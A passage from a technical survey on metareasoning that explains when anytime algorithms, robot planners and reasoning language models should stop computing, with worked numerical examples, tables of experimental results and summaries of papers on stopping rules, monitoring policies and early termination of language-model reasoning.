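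In the three-level example, the expected gain from a step is 1 point at level 1 and 24 points at level 2, so it increases with quality and the proof does not apply. If the three answers were instead worth 50, 70 and 76 points, the expected gains would be 10 points at level 1 and 3 at level 2. Since each step subtracts 5 points, the myopic rule would continue from level 1 and stop at level 2, which is also the best policy.

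*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives a similar condition for an algorithm whose rate of improvement is known in advance. If returns diminish and the cost of time never grows more slowly, the extra value and extra cost of continuing can balance at only one moment, which is the best time to stop. Otherwise, the controller may have to compare several candidate stopping times, because one that is better than those around it may not be the best overall.

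An algorithm whose answers improve little at first and much more later fails this condition. Suppose that running for one, two, three or four minutes adds 1, 2, 30 or 34 points to the value of the answer, and each minute of running time subtracts 5. The net results are −4, −8, 15 and 14, so three minutes is best, but a controller that looks only one minute ahead never starts. This pattern is plausible for any method that must do preparatory work before its answers improve.

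How often the myopic rule makes this mistake depends on the algorithm. In Horvitz's experience with Protos on medical decisions, one-step estimates usually led to the same result as estimates that looked further ahead. Once the value of computation had fallen to zero or below, it tended to stay there. But in some cases it soon became positive again, and the one-step rule would have stopped too early.

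He therefore gave Protos a longer lookahead. If solving one more subproblem does not seem worthwhile, the program estimates the value of solving two, then three, and so on up to a limit. If it finds a positive value, it solves one subproblem and repeats the analysis with the new result. In the three-level example, it estimates a value of −4 for solving one subproblem and 53.5 − 50 = 3.5 for solving two, so it solves the first and repeats the analysis. It continues after a success and stops after a failure, so it gets the full 55.5 points.

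This remedy can still miss worthwhile computation, because each estimate assumes that the controller will complete a set number of steps and then act. Suppose each step in the example subtracts 8 points instead of 5. One step gives an average of 43 points and two steps give 47.5, both worse than stopping with 50, so the lookahead method stops. But a controller that takes one step and continues only after a success gets 60 points half the time and 42 the other half, an average of 51. The first step is worthwhile only because the controller can decide about the second after seeing the result of the first.

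### Working backwards from the last step

A controller can account for these later decisions by working backwards from the end. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996), in *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving*, introduced a monitoring technique of this kind, and their 2001 article develops it further. The method calculates V(q_i, t), the expected utility of having an answer of quality q_i at time t if the controller makes the best decisions from then on:

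V(q_i, t) = the larger of U(q_i, t) and Σ Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) × V(q_j, t + Δt), summed over all quality levels q_j

The first quantity is the utility of stopping now, and the second is the expected value of continuing for one more step. Unlike the myopic estimate, the second uses V instead of U for the next moment, so it includes the option to continue again.

This definition refers to values at later times, which the controller must know first. It therefore starts at the last permitted moment, where it has to stop and V equals U. In the three-level example, V after two steps is 40 at level 1, 42 at level 2 and 90 at level 3. The controller can then calculate the values after one step:

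| Level after one step | Stop | Continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 42 = 41 | stop |
| 2 | 47 | 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 90 = 66 | continue |

At the start, stopping gives 50 and continuing gives an average of 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 66 = 55.5, so the controller should continue. The resulting policy is to take one step, check the answer, and take the second step only if the first succeeded. No other policy has a higher average in this example if checking subtracts nothing from these values.

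The stopping problem is a small Markov decision process. Its states are combinations of quality and time, and its actions are to stop or continue. The algorithm being controlled may be working on a problem with millions of possible answers, but the controller only needs to distinguish a few levels of quality. With 20 quality levels and 20 points in time, it has to compute 400 values. Each requires an average over at most 20 possible next levels, so the calculation takes about 8,000 multiplications. In general, the work grows with the number of time points and the square of the number of quality levels. A designer can do this calculation once, before the system goes into use, and the controller then looks up its decision in a table at run time.

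The method relies on the Markov assumption, which here means that future progress depends only on the current quality. The assumption fails if some problems are harder than others and the current quality doesn't reflect the difference.

Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with a 0.9 chance of improvement at each step, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. On a new problem, the chance of improvement is 0.5, as in the example. But after one failed step, the problem is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, and the next step has only a 0.18 chance of success. Suppose the controller then has two steps left, still has a level 1 answer, and can check for free. A table calculated with a chance of 0.5 throughout gives the value of continuing as 55.5 points, so the controller continues. But the table's policy actually yields about 48.8 points on average, and the controller should have stopped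 with 50.

A designer can fix this by adding information to the state, and here the number of failed steps so far would be enough. This makes the table larger, so the designer needs more recorded runs to estimate the probabilities. Coarse quality levels can cause a similar problem. If one level covers 80% to 90% of the best possible quality, the table treats answers at 81% and 89% alike, although the answer at 89% is more likely to reach the next level soon. Finer levels reduce this error but leave fewer past runs for estimating each level's probabilities. Designers can also use other signs of progress, including predictions from a program that has learned from earlier runs.

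### When each check has a cost

Checking progress can take time that the algorithm could have spent improving its answer. The controller may have to suspend the algorithm, evaluate its current answer and work out what to do next. Protos incurred this overhead after every subproblem. Horvitz accounted for it by subtracting the time needed for each check from the time available for computation. He pointed out that the last check always takes time too, even though its only result is that the system stops.

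If checks have a cost, the controller should also decide how long to wait before the next one. Hansen and Zilberstein's method lets the controller choose the running time Δt together with one of two options for what to do when that time is up. If the controller acts without checking, the expected utility is

Σ Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) × U(q_j, t + Δt)

If it checks and then decides again, the expected utility is

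Σ Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) × V(q_j, t + Δt) − C

where C is the cost of one check. V(q_i, t) is now the highest value that any combination of running time and option can give. The choice to stop immediately is included as a running time of zero with no check.

In the three-level example, checking after the first step gives 55.5 − C points, and running both steps without checking gives 53.5. The controller should check if C is less than 2 and otherwise run both steps. The myopic rule stops at the start, which is wrong however large C is.

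The value of the check also depends on how many points each step deducts. If the deduction is less than 1 point, the controller should take the second step even after a failure, so the check can't change its decision and is worth nothing. As the deduction rises from 1 to 6.75 points, the value of the check rises from zero to about 2.9, because stopping early saves more. Above 6.75, a controller that can't check should not start. The value of the check then falls, reaching zero at a deduction of about 8.7, because the computation becomes less worthwhile even with a check.

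The table below gives the best policy for when to look if the algorithm has time for three steps and each step subtracts 5 points from the score. "Act" means using the algorithm's current answer without checking it first.

| Current level | Steps left | If a check costs 1 | If a check costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stop now | stop now |
| 1 | 2 | run 1 step, then check | run 2 steps, then act |
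| 1 | 3 | run 2 steps, then check | run 3 steps, then act |
| 2 | 1 | run 1 step, then act | run 1 step, then act |
| 2 | 2 | run 1 step, then check | run 2 steps, then act |
| 2 | 3 | run 1 step, then check | run 1 step, then check |

When the answer is at level 1, three steps remain, and a check deducts 1 point, the controller should run two steps before checking. It would continue after the first step whether that step succeeded or failed, so an earlier check would lose a point without affecting its decision. After two steps, a check is worth more than the point it deducts. The controller should then stop if the answer is still at level 1 or has reached level 3, and continue if it is at level 2.

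If a check deducts 3 points, the controller does better to run all three steps without checking and use the result. But with three steps left at level 2, it should check after one step even with the larger deduction, because there is an even chance that the answer will have reached level 3 by then and further steps would be wasted. A controller that checked at regular intervals would follow neither pattern.

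Choosing the running time makes the table take more computation, because the controller has to compare every possible Δt for each combination of quality and time. With 20 quality levels and 20 points in time, the upper limit rises from about 8,000 multiplications to about 160,000, which is still small, and the designer can do the calculation in advance. The designer also needs profiles for longer intervals. These can be derived from the single-step profile if the Markov assumption holds, but otherwise it is safer to estimate them directly from past runs.

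Agents that act in the world face a similar choice about when to look at their surroundings. A robot can look after every action, or carry out an entire plan without looking. In *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution*, Hansen (1994) points out that the best policy is likely to lie between these extremes if looking uses time or other resources. His planner varies the interval between observations so that an agent can look more often when it needs to.

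This problem can be much harder than monitoring an anytime algorithm. Between checks, the controller of an anytime algorithm only has to let the algorithm run, but a robot has to choose actions without knowing exactly what situation it is in. Its best next action can depend on its last observation and everything it has done since. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025) formulates a version of the problem with infinitely many states and finds that computing the best policy is intractable in general. It therefore considers simpler policies that limit how many steps in a row the agent may take without looking, and bounds how much worse they can be than the best policy.

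### Does monitoring pay in practice?

In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, written around 1990, Breese and Horvitz (2013) tested step-by-step monitoring on a two-phase task. Their program had to calculate probabilities in a belief network, a set of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. It first had to group the variables into clusters. A better grouping makes the calculation faster, but searching for one takes time. The value of the result depended only on when it arrived, so the program had to decide when to stop searching and start calculating.

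Breese and Horvitz compared two policies on randomly generated networks of 30 variables. One accepted the first grouping that the search produced. The other searched in half-second increments and, after each one, compared the expected value of stopping with that of searching for another half second. The comparison used the estimated calculation time for the best grouping so far and statistics on how much further search had reduced this estimate for other networks. The researchers call this procedure greedy because it doesn't plan a whole sequence of decisions.

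The results depended on how delay affected the answer's value. Monitoring helped substantially with some of the quadratic value functions, under which delay sharply reduced value. Any one increment of search was unlikely to find a better grouping, but a better grouping could save enough to justify the search. When value declined slowly, at a linear or exponential rate, the monitoring policy usually stopped after one increment and did slightly worse than the simple policy. With deadlines, the two policies did equally well. Whether the program met a deadline depended more on the network it received than on how it divided its time.

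These gains were modest partly because the first grouping was already very good, which left the controller little to decide. The experiment compared monitoring with doing no further search, not with the best search time chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from watching progress and how much from searching longer. In the three-level example, the best fixed running time gains 3.5 of the 5.5 points that a controller can gain over stopping at once, and free checks add the other 2.

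Monitoring probably helps most when runs differ widely, when the current answer is a good predictor of future progress, and when a check takes little computation compared with what it might save. Breese and Horvitz note that a controller that can't observe an algorithm's progress must treat it as a black box and rely on statistics for the whole class of problems. They also warn that the effort of making the comparison can outweigh its benefits.

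Horvitz reduced the time Protos spent deciding whether to continue reasoning. Before the program could make its full estimate of the value of continuing, it had to update the weights of all the subproblems to reflect the patient's symptoms. In an emergency, even that delay might be too long. So Protos first made a rough estimate from the average progress of past runs. If this gave no reason to continue, it recommended an action at once, and otherwise it made the full estimate. The rough estimate can be wrong for an unusual patient, but it lets Protos respond sooner. Deciding how much effort to put into such estimates is a further problem of reasoning about reasoning.

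### When the situation changes too

Where outside events can change the value of an answer unpredictably, as in intensive care, the controller should watch the situation as well as the answer. It can do so by adding the condition of the environment, s, to the state:

V(q_i, s, t) = the larger of U(q_i, s, t) and the expected value of V at time t + Δt, averaged over the possible new qualities and new conditions

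If the environment changes independently of the algorithm, the probability of each combination of new quality and new condition is the product of their separate probabilities. The rest of the method stays the same.

Suppose that in the three-level example a step costs 5 points if it begins in calm conditions and 30 if it begins in urgent ones. Conditions are calm at the start, but there is a one-in-five chance that they will become urgent during the first step. The average results, if checks are free, are:

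| What the controller does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Stops at once | 50 |
| Runs both steps without checking | 48.5 |
| Takes one step, then checks only the conditions | 52 |
| Takes one step, then checks only the answer | 53 |
| Takes one step, then checks both | 53.6 |

The controller that checks both the answer and the conditions takes the second step only if the answer has reached level 2 and conditions are still calm. In this case, stopping at once is at least as good as any fixed running time, but the computation is worth starting if the controller can watch either the conditions or the answer. If the controller already checks the answer, watching the conditions adds only 0.6 points, so it is worth doing only if its overhead is less than 0.6 points.

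The table grows quickly as the controller distinguishes more conditions. With 20 quality levels, 20 points in time and 10 conditions, the basic stopping rule requires up to 800,000 multiplications instead of 8,000. The designer also has to estimate how likely each condition is to change into each other one, which may be difficult for rare emergencies. If several agents run their own algorithms and the value of one agent's answer depends on what the others have found, whether that agent should stop also depends on the others' progress. *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) extends the monitoring approach to such groups.

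## Stopping when progress is hard to measure or predict

The stopping rules described so far require the true quality of the current answer and a performance profile that fits the problem at hand, but a controller often lacks one or both. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion. This can take days or weeks, and may be impossible if the problems are very hard. A designer who changes the algorithm, the type of problem or the computer has to build a new profile.

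### Estimates and bounds in place of true quality

When the best answer is unknown, a controller can estimate the quality of the current answer by comparing it with something easier to calculate. For the travelling salesman problem, Svegliato and colleagues divide the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities, by the length of the current tour. The tree is never longer than the best tour, because removing one road from a tour leaves roads that still connect every city.

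Suppose the tree is 75 units long, the best tour 100 and the current tour 125. The true quality is 100/125, or 0.8, but the estimate is 75/125, or 0.6. On this problem the estimate is always three quarters of the true quality. It rises whenever the tour improves, but it understates each gain by a quarter, so a controller that weighs gains against the time they take will tend to stop too early. The controller can't correct for this, because the fraction varies between problems with the length of the best tour, which is unknown.

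Bounds on the best answer, like those in anytime weighted A*, are another substitute. Solvers for mixed-integer optimization, where some variables must be whole numbers, normally stop when the cost of their best solution is close enough to a lower bound on the cost of any solution. This can waste a lot of time. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) describes a power-grid problem in which the solver found the best solution after about 57 seconds but needed nearly 120 to prove that it was good enough.

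Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best one. The network uses the solver's bounds, the elapsed time and the amount of search so far, and the solver stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. To allow for the network's errors, they set the threshold with a separate group of solved problems, usually 100. They choose the loosest threshold at which at least 96 of the 100 runs would have stopped with a solution within 0.1% of the best. If the next problem comes from the same distribution, the solver's chance of stopping with such a solution is at least 96/101, or about 95%. An inaccurate network saves less time, but the guarantee still holds.

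On five of six families of problems, the method stopped 66% to 95% sooner than a leading commercial solver that used its own bounds. On the sixth it stopped only 8% sooner, because the commercial solver could prove a solution good soon after finding it. The user doesn't have to say how much delay matters, only to choose an acceptable error and how often the solver may exceed it. However, the method needs hundreds of solved problems like the new one; Clarke and Stellato used 800 to train each network. The guarantee also weakens if the problems change. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the old and new distributions, the guaranteed 95% becomes 85%.

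### Fitting a curve to the current run

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein's controller does not use data from previously solved problems. It records the quality of the answer at each check, fits a curve to these values and extends it to predict future quality. The designer chooses a general shape for the curve, such as a logarithm, that rises quickly and then levels off. The controller stretches and shifts this shape to match the current run.

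Suppose the solution's quality is 40, 60 and 70 points at the first three checks, and each further interval of computation lowers the solution's value by 4 points. A curve whose gains keep halving predicts a quality of 75 at the next check. The predicted gain of 5 points exceeds the 4 points lost to delay, so the controller continues. If the quality is only 72, the controller fits the curve again, predicts a gain of less than 4 points and stops.

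One version of the controller considers only the predicted answer at the next check. The other compares the current utility with the best utility anywhere on the predicted curve. Svegliato and colleagues tested both on travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, against Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring methods with a profile compiled in advance. The table gives the range of average losses across the different problem sizes, relative to the best achievable utility:

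| Source of predictions | Looking ahead over the whole run | Looking one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the current run | 1.1–1.6% | 14–37% |
| Profile compiled in advance | 1.8–3.7% | 34–57% |

Curve fitting did better in both columns, but looking further ahead made a much larger difference than changing the source of the predictions.

Curve fitting also did better than the profile on scheduling and assignment problems, and on a robot path planner that gradually reduces the risk of hitting an obstacle. With the longer lookahead, curve fitting's average utility on three maps was 87 to 88, compared with 56 to 79 for the profile. On a physical robot, the controller accepted a dangerous route through some boxes when the penalty for delay was high, and planned a route around them when it was low.

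Curve fitting can outperform Hansen and Zilberstein's optimal policy because that policy is optimal only if its profile is exact. Curve fitting is less accurate at the start of a run, when there is little data to fit. In the travelling salesman tests, its largest prediction error was as high as 21% at first and fell below 7% by the end. The method also needs a known cost of time, a quality estimate at every check, and progress that roughly follows the chosen curve.

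### Learning a stopping rule by trial and error

A controller can also learn when to stop without predicting quality. *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* (Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. The controller observes the quality of the answer and the elapsed time, then stops or continues. The reward for continuing is the resulting change in utility, and the reward for stopping is zero. The rewards from a run therefore add up to the total change in utility from the start until the controller stops.

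In this approach, the controller learns directly how much stopping and continuing tend to be worth in each situation. Researchers call it model-free because the controller never estimates the probability of reaching each quality level.

Svegliato and colleagues trained their controllers on 5,000 random problems of each kind. For comparison, they compiled a profile from 2,000 problems solved to completion and used it to calculate a stopping policy by working backwards. Some of the learning controllers stored a separate value for each combination of quality and time in a table. Others represented the values with a smooth function built from waves, called a Fourier basis. The average losses across 100 test problems of each size were:

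| Test problems | Policy from a profile | Learned, with a table | Learned, with a smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 9–15% | 9–26% | 2–7% |
| Job scheduling | 3–6% | 14–18% | 1–3% |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 4–7% | 3–4% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Robot paths | 11–12% | 4–7% | 2–3% |

The controllers with smooth functions did best throughout, but those with tables did worse than the profile on every scheduling problem and nearly every travelling salesman problem. A likely reason is that a controller with a table has to learn each entry separately, while one with a smooth function also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. So the method's success depends on how the controller represents what it has learned, as well as on learning without a model.

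The tests do not show whether reinforcement learning is better than curve fitting, because the 2020 experiments did not include curve fitting. Comparing losses across the two papers doesn't answer the question either, because the test conditions must have differed. The profile method lost 2% to 4% on travelling salesman problems in the 2018 tests and 9% to 15% in 2020.

A learning controller can keep adjusting while it is in use. After the number of cities changed, the controllers with smooth functions adapted within 1,000 problems. But a controller has to try actions that look worse to learn, so some of its early decisions will be poor. Poor decisions matter little in simulation but much more if a robot acts on the results. The controller also still needs to know how much value a result loses with delay, and it needs an estimate of the result's quality at each check.

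### Sudden improvements in motion planning

Progress in robot motion planning often comes in jumps. *Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) gives an example with RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of random movements from the robot's starting position and keeps looking for shorter paths. A wall stands between the robot and its goal, with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide gap further away. The planner usually finds a way through the wide gap first. The path may then improve very little until a random movement passes through the narrow gap and the path suddenly becomes much shorter. A curve fitted to the path lengths before this jump can't predict it, but records of earlier runs on similar maps can show how often such jumps occur.

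To compare runs on different maps, Sung and colleagues define quality as the fraction of the possible improvement that the planner has achieved. If its first path is 600 metres long, its current path is 500 and the shortest possible path is 400, the quality is 0.5. Since the shortest length is unknown, they train a neural network to predict it from an image of the map. In tests on three sets of maps, the average utility was 0.63 to 0.70 when the controller knew the true shortest length and 0.58 to 0.66 when it used the network's predictions. When the controller used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, utility was only about 0.4 on two of the sets.

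Each recorded run shows in hindsight when the controller should have stopped. Sung and colleagues label every check before that point "continue" and every check after it "stop", then train neural networks to predict the labels. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the labels leave out how much each decision matters. Suppose continuing would lose 1 point in six of ten similar situations and gain 10 points in the other four. Continuing gains 3.4 points on average, but a network that chooses the more common label will stop.

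They trained their controllers on 4,500 recorded runs and compared them with two simple rules. One stopped after a fixed time and the other at a fixed quality, both chosen from the training runs. Utility was wq − (1 − w)t, with quality and time both on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for RRT* include:

| Stopping method | Quality matters most (w = 0.8) | Time matters most (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
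| Best choice in hindsight | 0.677 | 0.096 |
| Network that reads the whole run so far | 0.670 | 0.074 |
| Network that reads a few chosen features | 0.658 | 0.079 |
| Policy calculated from estimated probabilities | 0.663 | 0.031 |
| Fixed time | 0.575 | 0.072 |
| Fixed quality | 0.634 | −0.283 |

Learning helped considerably when quality mattered most. When time mattered most, a fixed stopping time did almost as well as the networks, and equally well with another planner, Lazy PRM*. The fixed-quality rule did very badly because it didn't stop runs that were slow to reach the target.

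The policy based on probabilities used only quality and time. Adding how long the path had gone without improving and its recent rate of improvement made the predictions much more accurate, but estimating the probabilities then took more than a day instead of 11 seconds.

These controllers start work once the planner has found a path, but the time needed to find that first path can also vary greatly. *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) proposes stopping slow runs and starting again. Suppose a randomized planner has an even chance of finding a path in one second and otherwise takes 100 seconds. Letting it finish takes 50.5 seconds on average, while restarting it every second until it succeeds takes 2. If the distribution of running times is unknown, the planner can follow a restart schedule that Luby and others published in 1993. Its expected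 running time grows at most in proportion to T log T, where T is the expected time of the best possible strategy. Restarting requires no quality estimate, only a check of whether the planner has found a path. A robot with several candidate plans must also decide which to work on. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem under a deadline.

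### Plans of unknown value

A motion planner can measure the length of its current path, but when the results of actions are uncertain, a planner may have no measure of how good its current plan is, because the expected cost depends on everything that could happen while the agent follows it. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) study this problem for planners that solve Markov decision processes.

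Budd and colleagues' planner calculates upper and lower bounds on expected cost. A controller could use the midpoint as an estimate, but the midpoint can stay the same while the plan improves. For example, it stays at 50 if the bounds narrow from 10–90 to 40–60. The controller could instead evaluate the plan properly at every check, but in their experiments this increased the computation needed by 50% to 100%.

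They therefore train a controller to decide when to stop without being given the plan's quality. Its inputs are features of the planner's progress, the cost of further thinking, and a few facts about the problem, such as how often the agent's actions fail. Each time the controller stops the planner during training, a simulation runs the plan repeatedly to estimate its cost. The controller learns through reinforcement learning which inputs tend to go with good plans.

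The controller can also change the planner's settings. This technique comes from *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), which used it to adjust the weight in anytime weighted A* during a run. When planning carried a high penalty, Budd and colleagues' controller learned to use settings that produced rough plans quickly.

Budd and colleagues tested their controller on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated tasks, collecting treasure from the sea floor and driving round a race track. Its total cost of planning and acting was lower in both tasks than that of controllers that used the midpoint or a full evaluation. In the treasure task, the midpoint controller tended to stop too early because the bounds were very loose at first, and the full-evaluation controller learned to stop almost at once because each check required so much computation.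 On the race track, information about the planner's progress made no significant difference, so the controller probably relied mainly on elapsed time and the facts about the problem. Budd and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed stopping time, which had done well in some of the motion-planning tests.

### Planning while the robot moves

When a robot keeps moving while it plans, delay also makes its current plan go out of date. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) consider robots that carry out a short sequence of actions while calculating the next sequence. A longer sequence gives the planner more time, but the robot can't respond to new observations until the sequence ends. Most controllers use a fixed length, but Magnino and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose the length each time, based on the robot's situation, its current plan and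 statistics about the planner's search.

In simulation, a ground robot had to reach its goal without hitting moving obstacles. Each step lasted a tenth of a second, and the success rates over 100 trials per scenario were:

| Scenario | Learned length | 1 step | 5 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a wall | 97% | 12% | 73% | 63% |
| Merging past another robot | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
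| Crossing a lane of moving obstacles | 99% | 78% | 92% | 8% |

No fixed length did well in all three scenarios. In the merging task, the learned controller planned for longer at the start, then switched to very short sequences as the other robot passed. The planner's statistics included how soon the plan might become unsafe and how far objects had strayed from their predicted positions. Without these statistics, the overall success rate fell from 98% to 86%. The same controller worked on a physical robot.

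Adapting the length does not always help. When a simulated arm pushed a block into position, the controller chose eight steps throughout and did exactly as well as the best fixed length. The planner's model of this task was exact and nothing disturbed the block, so the arm gained little from frequent observations.

The method has no separate penalty for time, but the designer still influences how much delay matters through the reward. The ground robot's reward subtracts its squared distance from the goal at every step and 3,000 points for a collision, so changing the balance between these penalties could change how long the robot plans. Training used about five million decisions, which would be impractical without a fast simulator.

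In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) train a controller to make the simpler choice between planning and using a fast policy that maps observations directly to actions. The controller decides partly from a score of the fast policy's uncertainty. As the fast policy improves, the controller can stop using the planner altogether.

More planning can also make a robot's actions worse. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) examines robots that use a learned model of the world to predict the results of their actions. It reports that stopping when the predicted cost no longer falls can save computation. But a long search may find actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The predicted cost then keeps falling while the real result gets worse, and none of the stopping signals tested dealt with this reliably. A controller therefore needs some check on its predictions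 from outside the model.

### Several agents that see only their own progress

Stopping is harder still when several agents work on parts of one problem and none can see how far the others have got. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of holding a poor or a good answer. Both must stop as soon as either decides to. One more step would change their joint utility by these invented amounts:

| | Agent B's answer is poor | Agent B's answer is good |
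|---|---|---|
| Agent A's answer is poor | −5 | +6 |
| Agent A's answer is good | +6 | −8 |

An agent with a poor answer might reason that another step is worth (−5 + 6)/2, or half a point on average, and continue. With a good answer, it would expect continuing to lose a point, so it would stop. But if both agents reason like this, they continue only when both answers are poor, which loses 5 points. This happens a quarter of the time, so they lose 1.25 points on average and would do better to always stop at once. Their best policy is for A to continue only with a poor answer and B only with a good one, which gains 1.5 points on average. Neither agent can find this policy without considering what the other will do.

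Carlin and Zilberstein prove that finding the best joint policy is NP-complete, even if each agent can check its own answer without penalty. They solve the problem as a decentralized Markov decision process, in which each agent observes only its own state but all of them share the reward. An agent's state is the last quality it observed, the time of that observation and the current time. It can continue, check or stop. Continuing only advances the clock, so the agent learns its answer's current quality only by checking. A check draws the new quality from the performance profile according to the time since the last check. As soon as any agent stops, the agents receive the utility of their combined answers, minus a penalty for any checks.

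In this formulation, one agent's actions never change another agent's state, and only the reward links the agents. Carlin and Zilberstein can therefore use an existing method for such problems. One way to carry it out is to improve each agent's policy alternately while holding the other's fixed.

They tested the approach on two simulated rovers planning routes to collect rock samples, with a profile built from 10,000 simulated runs. When each rover ignored the other's policy, both followed the same policy and never checked their progress. With joint planning, one rover ran for three steps before its first check and the other ran for one. Calculating these policies took about three seconds.

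The agents can do better if they can share their progress, but they then have to decide when communication is worthwhile. Calculating policies for this version took about two minutes for the rover problem and six for a network-flow problem. Carlin and Zilberstein also assume that each agent's progress is independent of the others'. If two rovers are planning routes across the same difficult terrain, slow progress by one suggests slow progress by the other, but their model does not use this information.

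## Stopping a language model's step-by-step reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and puts a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. More reasoning usually makes the answer more accurate, but every token takes time and money. The model normally stops reasoning when it generates the marker. A controller can turn the model into an anytime algorithm by inserting the marker earlier and making the model answer from what it has written so far.

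Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example with the open model Qwen3-32B. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Cutting the reasoning at earlier points gave these answers:

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
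|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model first gave Allen's present age, then two wrong answers, and had the right one by 512 tokens. It spent the second half of its reasoning confirming that answer. Each forced answer took only four or five tokens. The controller got these answers from copies of the partial reasoning, so the original run could continue unaffected.

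Researchers call this technique budget forcing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) credits it to a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues. It also describes models that get caught in a repetitive loop and never finish reasoning, so they only give an answer if forced. For users who can't easily force an answer because they can't insert the marker, *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes starting a new request with reasoning switched off and pasting in the partial reasoning as text.

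### Budgets and interruptions

A token limit announced at the start resembles a contract, because the model can plan its reasoning to fit. In practice, models are not very good at this. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that gave Qwen3-30B a word limit. The prompt cut token use by 56%, but average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 54.3%.

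A limit can also leave the model without an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) considers services where the reasoning and the answer share one output limit. Suppose 60% of runs finish within the limit and 90% of those are correct, while only 5% of the unfinished runs contain a correct answer. Overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, so a model that answers directly with 65% accuracy would do better. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts, for each question and token budget, the probabilities that the model will finish with a correct answer, finish with a wrong one, or not finish. Together, these probabilities form a performance profile.

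A forced answer resembles an interruption, since the preceding reasoning was not written to lead up to it. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) liken their approach to Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms. They point out that a busy service could cut its current runs short and allow longer ones when demand falls. A user who doesn't know the right budget could start with a small one and extend it without losing the work already done.

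### What a controller can watch

To stop at 512 tokens on Allen's problem, a controller has to detect that 109 is the model's final answer without being told that it is correct. Researchers have tried three main kinds of signal.

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to detect that the final answer has appeared from the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while generating each token. Another language model processes thousands of completed runs to locate where each run's final answer first appears. For training, every token before that place gets the label 0 and every later token gets 1. The classifier is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small prediction unit added. During a new run, it makes a prediction at every token, and the controller ends the reasoning once most of the last ten predictions are positive.

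The labels mark where the model reached its own final answer, whether right or wrong, so the training data needs no answer key. Nagle and colleagues report average reductions in reasoning length of 14% to 55% on four benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average response time on mathematics problems fell from about 33 seconds to 14.

The model's confidence in a trial answer is a second signal. DEER, developed by Chenxu Yang and colleagues, waits for a word such as "wait" or "but", which often marks a change of direction in the reasoning. It then makes the model give a trial answer and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the answer's tokens. If the mean exceeds a threshold, often 0.95, DEER stops the reasoning. With that threshold, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 scores 0.953, so the model stops. If the last probability were 0.80, the score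 would be 0.916 and the model would continue. Some related methods use entropy, which falls as the model concentrates its probability on one token.

Answer Convergence instead forces a trial answer at regular intervals and stops when enough consecutive answers match. On Allen's problem, a rule that requires two matching answers stops at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99. If the rule requires three, it stops at 1,024 tokens with the right answer, but its seven trial answers also use tokens, so it saves only about 8 of the 1,065 tokens that full reasoning and its answer would have taken.

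Agreement and confidence measure whether the answer has settled, but an answer can look settled while the model is still exploring. Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, therefore also checks the reasoning itself, using a small language model trained to recognise when a step only repeats the one before it. At the first repetitive step, PUMA makes the model give a trial answer, and at the next it asks for another. It stops the reasoning if the first answer had a confidence above 0.98, the second answer is the same, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03. In tests on five models, PUMA reduced the number of tokens by 26% on average without lowering accuracy.

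Some of the other methods did much worse in the same tests because their trial answers also used tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on graduate-level science questions, DEER used more than four times as many tokens as letting the model finish its reasoning.

### An audit of ten methods

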